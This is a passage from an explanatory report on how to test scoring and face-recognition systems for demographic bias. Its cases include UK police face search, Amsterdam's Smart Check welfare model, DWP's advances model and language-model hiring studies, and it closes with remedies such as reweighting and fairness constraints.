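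The 0.85 result is therefore weak evidence of equality, and the group that fared worst at every lower threshold also appears to fare worst at this one. This matters because the laboratory calls a system equitable if error rates do not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation has no practical consequences for people. The significance criterion makes it easier for a system to pass when the test is small, which an equivalence test would prevent.

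### Who a false match harms

The error rates in the tables describe the people in the search images, but a false match puts someone else at risk. If the police search for a Black woman who has never been in custody, the person at risk is someone who resembles her and whose photograph is in the database. That person usually has the same gender and ethnicity.

The laboratory counted the wrong candidates from each group to see who ends up on the lists. With equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. The police don't search for each group equally often, so the laboratory also weighted the searches to match arrest figures from 2020 to 2022. In the table below, the first column is derived from the arrest figures, and the second gives the laboratory's result, again at a threshold of 0.70.

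| | Share of searches | Share of top-ranked wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the wrong candidates is about nine times their share of searches, and Asian men's is almost four times theirs. White men are still the largest group among the wrong candidates because the police search for so many of them. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the software does. A force that searches for ethnic minorities disproportionately often could therefore put them under suspicion disproportionately often, even with unbiased software.

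As with the COMPAS scores, a higher threshold increases the relative imbalance between groups, but it also produces fewer wrong candidates for every group.

### From the test to real searches

These rates do not carry over directly to police work, mainly because the real database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. A larger database contains more strangers who happen to look like the person in the search image. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% against 180,000 images would become about 19% against 19 million. The real increase is probably smaller, since a few faces resemble many others and cause a large share of the false matches. Even so, a threshold that produced no false positives in the test may still produce some in use.

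The databases also differ in composition. Black women made up a sixth of the test database. If the national database resembles the arrest figures, they make up about 1% of it, or 190,000 images, six times as many as in the test. White men would have about 13 million images, more than 400 times as many as in the test. False positives would then rise for all groups, but most steeply for white men, and the ratio between the groups would probably be smaller than in the test. The balanced database was the right choice for testing whether the software itself treats groups differently, but a police force can't use the results to determine the gap in its own searches.

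The test images were sharp, with the whole face in view and about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook any that were out of focus. Police often have only a poor frame from a security camera. The laboratory warned that image quality can shift the scores of both correct and false matches, so a force may have to set the threshold for the kind of picture it uses. The laboratory also tested only the software, without the officers who check its results.

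### A warning, a higher threshold and a reversal

The Home Office had signs of a problem before it commissioned this test. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that earlier versions of the search tool were less accurate and had similar biases. The supplier's algorithm changed in 2021, and Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between ethnic groups.

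The Home Office ordered the laboratory's test in winter 2023. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the draft results that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, but had also greatly reduced the bias by race, age and gender.

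The fall from 56% to 14% in the share of searches that returned a result doesn't show whether the police lost real suspects or only wrong ones. Counting every suggested face as a lead assumes that the suspects were real. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 loses about 8% of the correct matches. If the 56% had all been correct matches on pictures of that quality, about 52% of searches would still have produced one. The much larger fall means either that most of the lost results were false matches, in which case the police lost very little, or that correct matches score far lower on poor images, in which case the complaint had merit. The council could have checked a sample of the lost results to find out which.

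Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at the Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. The chiefs cannot say they were unaware of the bias, but the equality duty from the *Bridges* case does not require a public body to eliminate every gap, so a court would have to ask whether they properly weighed the bias as well as whether they left it in place.

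The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police use. According to the Home Office summary, the rate of correct matches at that threshold is above 99%. In the laboratory's test, the rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police threshold is probably 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, the false positive rate for Black women was between 9.9% and 71.6%.

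### Publication after fourteen months

Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer on *Police*, Parallel Parliament's page of parliamentary questions about biometrics. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025, more than fourteen months after the police chiefs learned of the findings. It released the consultation on a legal framework for police face recognition at the same time.

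The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had heard nothing until the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for "urgent clarity". The local commissioners who oversee police forces also criticised the police. Their association, the APCC (2025), said that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards, and that nobody had told the affected communities about failures "known for some time".

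The Home Office replied that the test had found bias only "in a limited set of circumstances". That is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's tables. At thresholds of 0.80 or below, the false positive rate was higher for Asian people and for Black women than for white people in every comparison. These are the thresholds that fit the Home Office's own figure for correct matches.

The Home Office's stronger argument was that a trained operator looks at every face the software suggests, an investigating officer looks again, and nobody may act without other evidence. The police had reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments, and a new algorithm was coming. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to the ministerial answer, the inspectors were to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

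Wilding and Boffey report that by November 2025, police forces had recorded no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. The number of people police had questioned after a false match was unknown. The commissioners also knew of no one who had suffered, but said this was "more by luck than design".

### What the inspectors found

The main reason for tolerating a biased tool was that humans would check its results, but the inspectorate's findings in November 2026 showed that this checking sometimes failed. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective face recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small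 number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action.

The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They found that officers were submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that forces were keeping custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those custody photographs can therefore still be falsely matched.

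CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, takes more figures from the inspection. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above the figures in the police chiefs' documents, which are 56% before the threshold was raised and 14% while the higher threshold applied. The 74% and 56% figures may not cover quite the same searches, but the police have clearly not returned to a setting under which most searches produce no possible match.

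CaraComp also reports that officers do not always log their searches. Without a log, nobody can establish why a person became a suspect, which weakens the argument based on the lack of known wrongful arrests. An innocent person who is questioned but not arrested may never learn that their name came from a face recognition search.

Human checks can still help. The inspectors found the most serious failures in only a small number of cases, and an attentive officer will reject many false matches. But the software picks out the faces that look most like the suspect's, so the officer has to judge the cases where telling two people apart is hardest. Even an officer who rejected the same proportion of false matches in every group would leave the ratio of false match rates between groups unchanged. In *Bridges*, human checks were not enough to meet the equality duty.

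Ben Russell, the National Police Chiefs' Council's lead on face recognition, responded that the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities. Meanwhile, the ICO, the data protection regulator, has begun to audit forces. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports both good practice and areas for improvement from its first audits, which included retrospective searches in Leicestershire.

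Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* lists five bodies that share the supervision of police face recognition, an arrangement the government considers inefficient. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings, promised new safeguards and a single independent watchdog. A watchdog with the right to see test results at the same time as the police could have shortened the fourteen months.

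### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, MBSS, from the company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with a similar but not identical method and set of photographs. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) covers that test and says that, at some settings, the algorithm searches accurately with no significant variation between demographic groups. It doesn't name those settings or give error rates for each group.

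That result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", leaving out the condition about settings. Even the old Cognitec software had no significant gap in false positives at a setting of 0.85, and no false positives at all at 0.90. A test with a few hundred volunteers can show no significant variation even when there is a real gap of a percentage point or more. The numbers for each group, with confidence intervals, would let outsiders judge how large a gap the test could have missed.

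The history of the old software also shows that a good setting protects people only while the police use it. The Home Office says that evidence from the test will inform the recommended settings and that accuracy and fairness will be monitored in use. But it also says the police may consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", which would leave the decision with the organisations that lowered the threshold in 2024.

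In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm early in 2026 and to bring it into service that year. In November 2026 inspectors said that the algorithm in use still wrongly flags ethnic minorities more often, which suggests that forces were using the Cognitec software at least until the inspection.

### NIST's continuing tests

A national laboratory with 401 volunteers will struggle to measure rare errors. NIST, the American standards institute, has millions of government photographs. Developers send it their algorithms, and NIST tests them on these photographs, which the developers never see, and publishes the results. Testing is continuous, so a buyer can compare a supplier's current algorithm with its older versions and with competitors' algorithms.

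NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Women generally had more false positives than men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on whose faces a developer trains on. A few of the algorithms that search a whole database had no measurable gap in false positives.

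Those algorithms are now obsolete, and the best current ones make far fewer mistakes, but large ratios between groups' error rates have persisted. The system that performed best as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe, according to CaraComp, which cites the Federation of American Scientists.

This ratio compares two extremes out of many groups and doesn't measure how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That could be tolerable when a phone checks its owner's face, because the phone makes a single comparison. A search of 19 million photographs makes 19 million comparisons, so even very low rates produce false matches, mostly for the groups with higher rates.

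The NIST figure and the British test seem to conflict on age. In the British test, people aged 42 and over had the lowest false positive rate, 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80, compared with 5.2% for people in their twenties. This may be because three-quarters of the photographs in the reference database showed people of about 40 or younger, so the software had fewer faces of a similar age to confuse with an older person's. A force with more older people in its database could get a different result from the same software.

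NIST's tests are therefore best for choosing a product, because they are large enough to show small differences between algorithms. They do not cover a particular force's threshold, its photographs or the people in its database, so the force needs its own test at the threshold its officers will use.

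## Testing systems that score people when the right answer is only partly known

Someone testing a welfare fraud model has no equivalent of the National Physical Laboratory's photographs of volunteers, for which the right answers were known. Officials learn whether a claim is wrong only if they investigate it, and they mostly investigate claims that already look suspicious. This is called the selective labels problem, because the right answer, or label, is known only for people whom the system or an official selected for examination.

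The missing answers differ by use. In fraud detection, they are mostly about people the model did not flag, so missed fraud is hard to count. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, yet people who are wrongly refused have the strongest grievance. In policing, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

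The answers on file may also be wrong, as with the arrest records behind the COMPAS dispute.

### How uneven checking creates a gap

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 benefit claimants, 100 of whom are not entitled to the money. In each group, the model flags 60 of those 100 and also flags 90 of the 900 people who are entitled. The true error rates are the same in both groups, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40%.

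Officials investigate everyone the model flags. The model does not flag 850 people in each group, and officials check a random 10% of these people in the first group and 50% in the second, perhaps because they make more home visits where the second group lives.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged people checked | 85 | 425 |
| Of these, not entitled | 4 | 20 |
| Of these, entitled | 81 | 405 |
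| False positive rate among people checked | 90/171 = 53% | 90/495 = 18% |
| False negative rate among people checked | 4/64 = 6% | 20/80 = 25% |

A tester who used only the investigated cases would report that the model wrongly flags the first group three times as often and misses four times as much in the second. Both gaps come entirely from which cases were investigated. A bigger dataset would not remove them, because the percentages would be the same with a million people in each group.

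A common shortcut is to assume that everyone officials did not check is entitled. This nearly corrects the false positive rates, which become 9.6% and 9.8%, but leaves the false negative rates at 6% and 25%.

### Random audits and bounds

Because the extra checks were random, the tester can correct the distortion. Each unflagged person checked in the first group stands for ten people, and each in the second stands for two. The 4 missed cases in the first group and the 20 in the second both become 40, and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups.

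The correction fails if officials choose which claims to check. If they had picked the 85 most suspicious unflagged claims in the first group, they might have found 20 of the 40 missed cases, and multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 200. The agency therefore has to draw the sample at random. The checks also have to be equally accurate in both groups, which is more likely if the checkers don't know which claims the model flagged.

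Small audits give very uncertain estimates. If an audit finds 4 cases among 85 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The model could then have missed between 11 and 99 cases among the 850 unflagged people, which means a false negative rate between 15% and 62%.

Welfare agencies can afford larger samples, and some already draw them for other reasons. *Report on Accounts* (Davies, 2026), the annual audit of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) by the head of the National Audit Office, explains that the department estimates fraud and error by sampling claims. The sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26. If an agency also knew the claimants' gender and ethnicity, it could run a fraud model on claims sampled this way and compute the model's error rates by group.

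Random audits are harder to arrange elsewhere. A lender can, at some cost, approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. An employer can hardly hire people at random, and a court can't release defendants that way. If cases are assigned at random to judges or loan officers, a tester can learn something from the most lenient ones, who accept people their colleagues would refuse, but can't learn anything this way about people whom everyone refuses.

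Without a random sample, a tester can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest error rates that fit the known answers. Suppose the tester in the example does not know how officials chose whom to check. In the first group, the other 765 unflagged people could all be entitled or all be cheating, so the false negative rate could be anything from 6% to 93%.

The range narrows if we assume that officials tend to check the more suspicious claims first, because the unchecked people should then be no more likely to lack entitlement than the checked ones. Under this assumption, the false negative rate is between 6% and 40% in the first group and between 25% and 40% in the second. These ranges overlap, so a tester cannot tell from the data whether the rates differ. The false positive rate is between 9.6% and 10% in both groups. When most people are innocent, a tester can often estimate the false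 positive rate quite precisely while knowing little about the false negative rate.

### A biased target: the American health-care algorithm

Neither audits nor bounds help if the recorded outcome measures the wrong thing. The classic case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. If a patient's score was in the top 3%, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme.

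The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But at the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements showed a similar pattern.

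The disparity arose because the algorithm's target was spending. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm predicted this lower spending accurately and so ranked Black patients as less needy. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

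Changing the target recovered part of that difference. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% if the model predicted total cost, 21.0% if it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Among patients above the cut-off, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%.

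A tester who had accepted cost as the right answer would have passed the algorithm on calibration, no matter how many patients the test included. Before computing any rates, it therefore helps to check whether the recorded outcome is what the decision is supposed to depend on, and whether some groups are less likely to have it recorded. Even a count of illnesses is imperfect, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed.

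In this case the hospital had a better measure on file. When there isn't one, experts can relabel a sample of cases, preferably without seeing the earlier decision, the model's score or the person's group. This assumes that the files contain enough evidence and that the experts don't share the bias of the people who made the original decisions. Having two experts label the same cases separately can show how subjective the label is, but it won't reveal a prejudice they share.

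### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to deal with missing and doubtful answers when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications to investigate. The city took bias more seriously than most. Rotterdam, for example, told journalists at Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the Smart Check code and on results Amsterdam calculated for the journalists.

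Smart Check scored each application using 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

The model learned from past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although the existing process flagged only about 7% of people. The people investigators had cleared were not typical innocent applicants, because somebody had usually found them suspicious first. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

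As its measure of fairness, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. Its reason was that wrongful investigations do harm and that groups should bear this burden equally. The measure also has a practical advantage when labels are selective, because a tester can compute it by checking only the flagged cases. Its weakness is that it understates the risk to innocent people in a group with many guilty ones. The original model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality illustrate this:

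| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared 1.3 times as badly as Dutch ones on the city's measure, and their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, which makes the model look biased against the Dutch. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation, far more than among ordinary applicants, so none of these rates could reliably predict how the model would behave in use.

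The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a good way to count false positives, but checking only flagged applications could not show what the model missed. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

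To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the cleared cases. The two groups had almost the same false positive share in the retrained model. But the city corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared relatively worse after the reweighting, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew.

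In its entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also said the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

From June to August 2023 the city used the model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, so in most cases the bias had reversed. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found something, but it mostly led to more investigations, and that share barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the system because it had found it "still not fair and effective", in the Pulitzer Center's words.

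The model probably caused too many investigations because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain. The live applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, and a correction fitted to one population may not work for another. Chance may also have contributed, since three months of applications in one city produce a limited number of wrong flags in each group. The city could not compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced them completely. Sending a random share of applications through the old process would have made that comparison possible.

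The figures are also open to some doubt. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, and when the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results. The differences were small and did not substantively change the findings.

Amsterdam's first test found a bias before the model could affect anyone, and the pilot showed that the remedy had not lasted. If the city had stopped testing after the reweighting, it would have had a favourable report on a system that wrongly flagged women more often than men.

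### The British model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has had a fraud model in live use for years. It scores requests for advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A member of staff reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to pay.

The department was slow to disclose how the model treats different groups. Its annual report gave only the conclusion of a fairness analysis, that there were no immediate concerns, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The legal charity then obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age,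 disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often staff then refused to pay. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. A value of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

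| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department did not publish false positive rates, but its figures allow a rough estimate of their ratio. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and referrals of non-UK nationals were no more likely to be correct. A request from a non-UK national was therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred. Because most requests are honest, the ratio of false positive rates must be similar.

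The department regards a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, so that a group with more referrals also has a higher share of correct ones. This test is weak because it ignores the size of the ratios. Couples passed because both their ratios were below 1, but multiplying the two shows that staff refused couples' requests at only a fifth of the rate for single people, while the model referred couples almost as often as single people. The results for people over 44 and for non-UK nationals failed the test, and the department decided to retrain the model. It still judged that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model in use.

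It had some good arguments for this, since a person always makes the decision and honest claimants whom the model referred typically waited one extra day. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, adds that staff also receive a control group of requests and aren't told which requests the model picked. This blind review makes the labels more trustworthy, but staff can still make mistakes. If they wrongly refuse an honest person, the analysis counts the referral as correct.

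The assessment contains nothing on gender or ethnicity. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered the relevant question, and too few of the people the model flagged had answered. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could measure. It could therefore find minimal concerns of discrimination without knowing whether the model refers Black claimants or women more often.

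It also gave no false negative rates, even though staff check a random sample of low-risk requests partly to monitor missed fraud. The department's most senior official, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told Parliament that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. Over three years, staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, directly saving less than £5 million. The 2025 figures may no longer describe the model, since the department planned to retrain it and in July 2026 sent the committee a letter about an assessment of its effectiveness.

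Outside scrutiny has added little. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality bias and closed the matter in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the authority was satisfied, based on classified information, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". But a model can treat nationalities differently through proxies, and the department's own figures show that this one refers non-UK nationals more often.

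In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no rates. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's account of internal documents, reports that fairness analyses of several pilot models had found disparities.

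### Hiring tests that change only the name

Employers have even less information, because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers therefore often use a paired test, which doesn't require a known right answer because they change only the name on a CV and compare the results. The test relies on the name conveying little besides gender or ethnicity, but some names also suggest a person's age or social class.

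In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 language models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a model that ignored names would pick women exactly half the time. Across 30,800 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs affected their choices more than gender did.

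In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, assigning names and qualifications at random instead of using pairs. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the CVs. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men received lower ones. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A test by gender alone would have shown the advantage for women but not that Black men did worst.

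Other designs have produced the opposite result for gender. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank CVs by how closely the text matches a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the statistical comparisons and women's names in only 11.1%. These figures are shares of comparisons with a significant difference and do not measure the size of any disadvantage. Because the gender results differ between designs, an employer cannot infer the direction of bias in its own tool from tests of another kind of model.

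Those models are now old. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six current "decision models", which are language models that return a probability for each possible answer so that other software can act on the most likely one. The test used 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and was not specific to hiring. It varied the person's age, race and gender. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men, though the average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. Swapping a man for a woman changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 decisions, or 1% to 3.5%.

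Havinga also ran one model twice on identical questions, and 135 of its 9,450 answers (about 1.4%) changed. Changing the gender had an effect of similar size in some of the models. Testers who run each pair only once can therefore mistake random variation for bias, although random changes should not consistently favour one gender.

Paired tests are good evidence about differences in treatment. If changing only the name consistently shifts the decision in one direction, the name caused the difference. In law this is close to direct discrimination, and a company would struggle to defend it by pointing to qualifications, because they were identical.

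Paired tests do not measure error rates, because nobody has established which applicants were qualified. Suppose a hiring tool ignores names but rejects everyone with a career break, and 300 of 1,000 qualified women and 100 of 1,000 qualified men have had one. A paired test that changes only the name finds no difference, yet the false negative rate is 30% for women and 10% for men. The tool could even add a small bonus for women's names, so that the paired test showed a bias against men, and still reject more qualified women than qualified men.

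An employer that wants error rates has to create the missing answers. It could draw a random sample of applicants from each group, including those the tool rejected, and have experienced recruiters judge their CVs or interview them without seeing the tool's score. This would show how often the tool rejects people the recruiters consider qualified. The recruiters' judgements may also be biased, so it is worth checking them against the later performance of the people the employer hires, including some the tool would have rejected.

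## What to do when the test finds a gap

A tester who finds a gap should first confirm it on fresh data and look for its cause, because the right fix depends on the cause. In face recognition, for example, the cause might be biased labels or a camera that underexposes darker faces, and retraining the model will do little good if the problem is the camera.

The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the AI Act's order of preference for addressing the gap, which is redesign first, then controls, then information and training for deployers. A warning in the manual is therefore no substitute for a feasible redesign. The Act requires redesign only "as far as technically feasible", which Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, notes is weaker than the original wording, "as far as possible". Deman also describes a possible loophole. The duty to take measures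 covers only risks in a system's intended use, so a provider must assess a gap that appears only under foreseeable misuse but may not have to fix it. This could be a drafting mistake.

### Better inputs and better data

Improving the input can be the simplest remedy. An airport can light its passport gates better, and software can request a new photograph when a face appears too dark in the first one. This takes equipment and time, and it can replace a gap in error rates with a gap in rejections. If the software rejects 2% of lighter-skinned travellers' photographs and 10% of darker-skinned travellers', error rates on the accepted photographs may be equal, but darker-skinned travellers will have to try again five times as often. The tester should therefore count rejections as well as errors.

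More training data sometimes helps a great deal. After Gender Shades, Microsoft quickly improved its results for darker-skinned women by balancing its data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But images of different groups can still differ in other ways when their numbers are balanced. In BUPT-Balancedface, a training set with as many Asian and Indian faces as Caucasian and African ones, the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. The federation also compared successive versions of commercial systems in NIST's tests and found that some companies had substantially reduced the ratio between groups' false positive rates within two or three years, while others had made no progress or got worse.

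In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) recommend finding the group with the highest error rate, collecting more data on that group, and repeating the process. They tested a variant on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using an image generator to add varied faces from the group with the lowest accuracy instead of collecting new photographs. The groups combined gender with whether the person had the feature the model was detecting, such as glasses. Average accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Synthetic faces are easier to defend in training than in testing, because a developer who trains on them can still test the model on real people.

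If the labels are wrong, adding more data labelled the same way will repeat the error. The developer then has to relabel cases or change the target, as with the American health-care algorithm.

### Changing how the model learns

Reweighting keeps the data but makes some cases count more in training. The usual weight for a person is

weight = (group's share of the data × label's share of the data) / share with both

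Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied for jobs in the past, and recruiters rated 200 of the men and 100 of the women as qualified. Reweighting gives each qualified woman a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5 and each qualified man a weight of 0.75. In the weighted data, 150 people of each gender are qualified, so gender no longer predicts the rating. Reweighting takes little compute and works with many kinds of model. It makes sense if the recruiters were biased, but if the difference in qualifications was real, the model learns something false from the weighted data. Amsterdam's reweighting also shows that a correction fitted to old cases may not hold for new ones.

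A fairness constraint works during training itself. In a common version, the developer adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap

The penalty's weight, λ, reflects how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up to narrow the gaps. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) penalises the worst gaps across several demographic attributes and reports that diagnostic performance was maintained. Such a penalty requires group labels for the training data, and the developer may have to train many models to find a suitable λ.

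### Levelling down

A gap in error rates can shrink without anyone getting better results. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for making results worse for the better-served group without helping the other group. Their example is software that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer can make it flag more Black patients until there are too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by making the software miss more cancers in white patients, but this finds no more cancers in Black patients.

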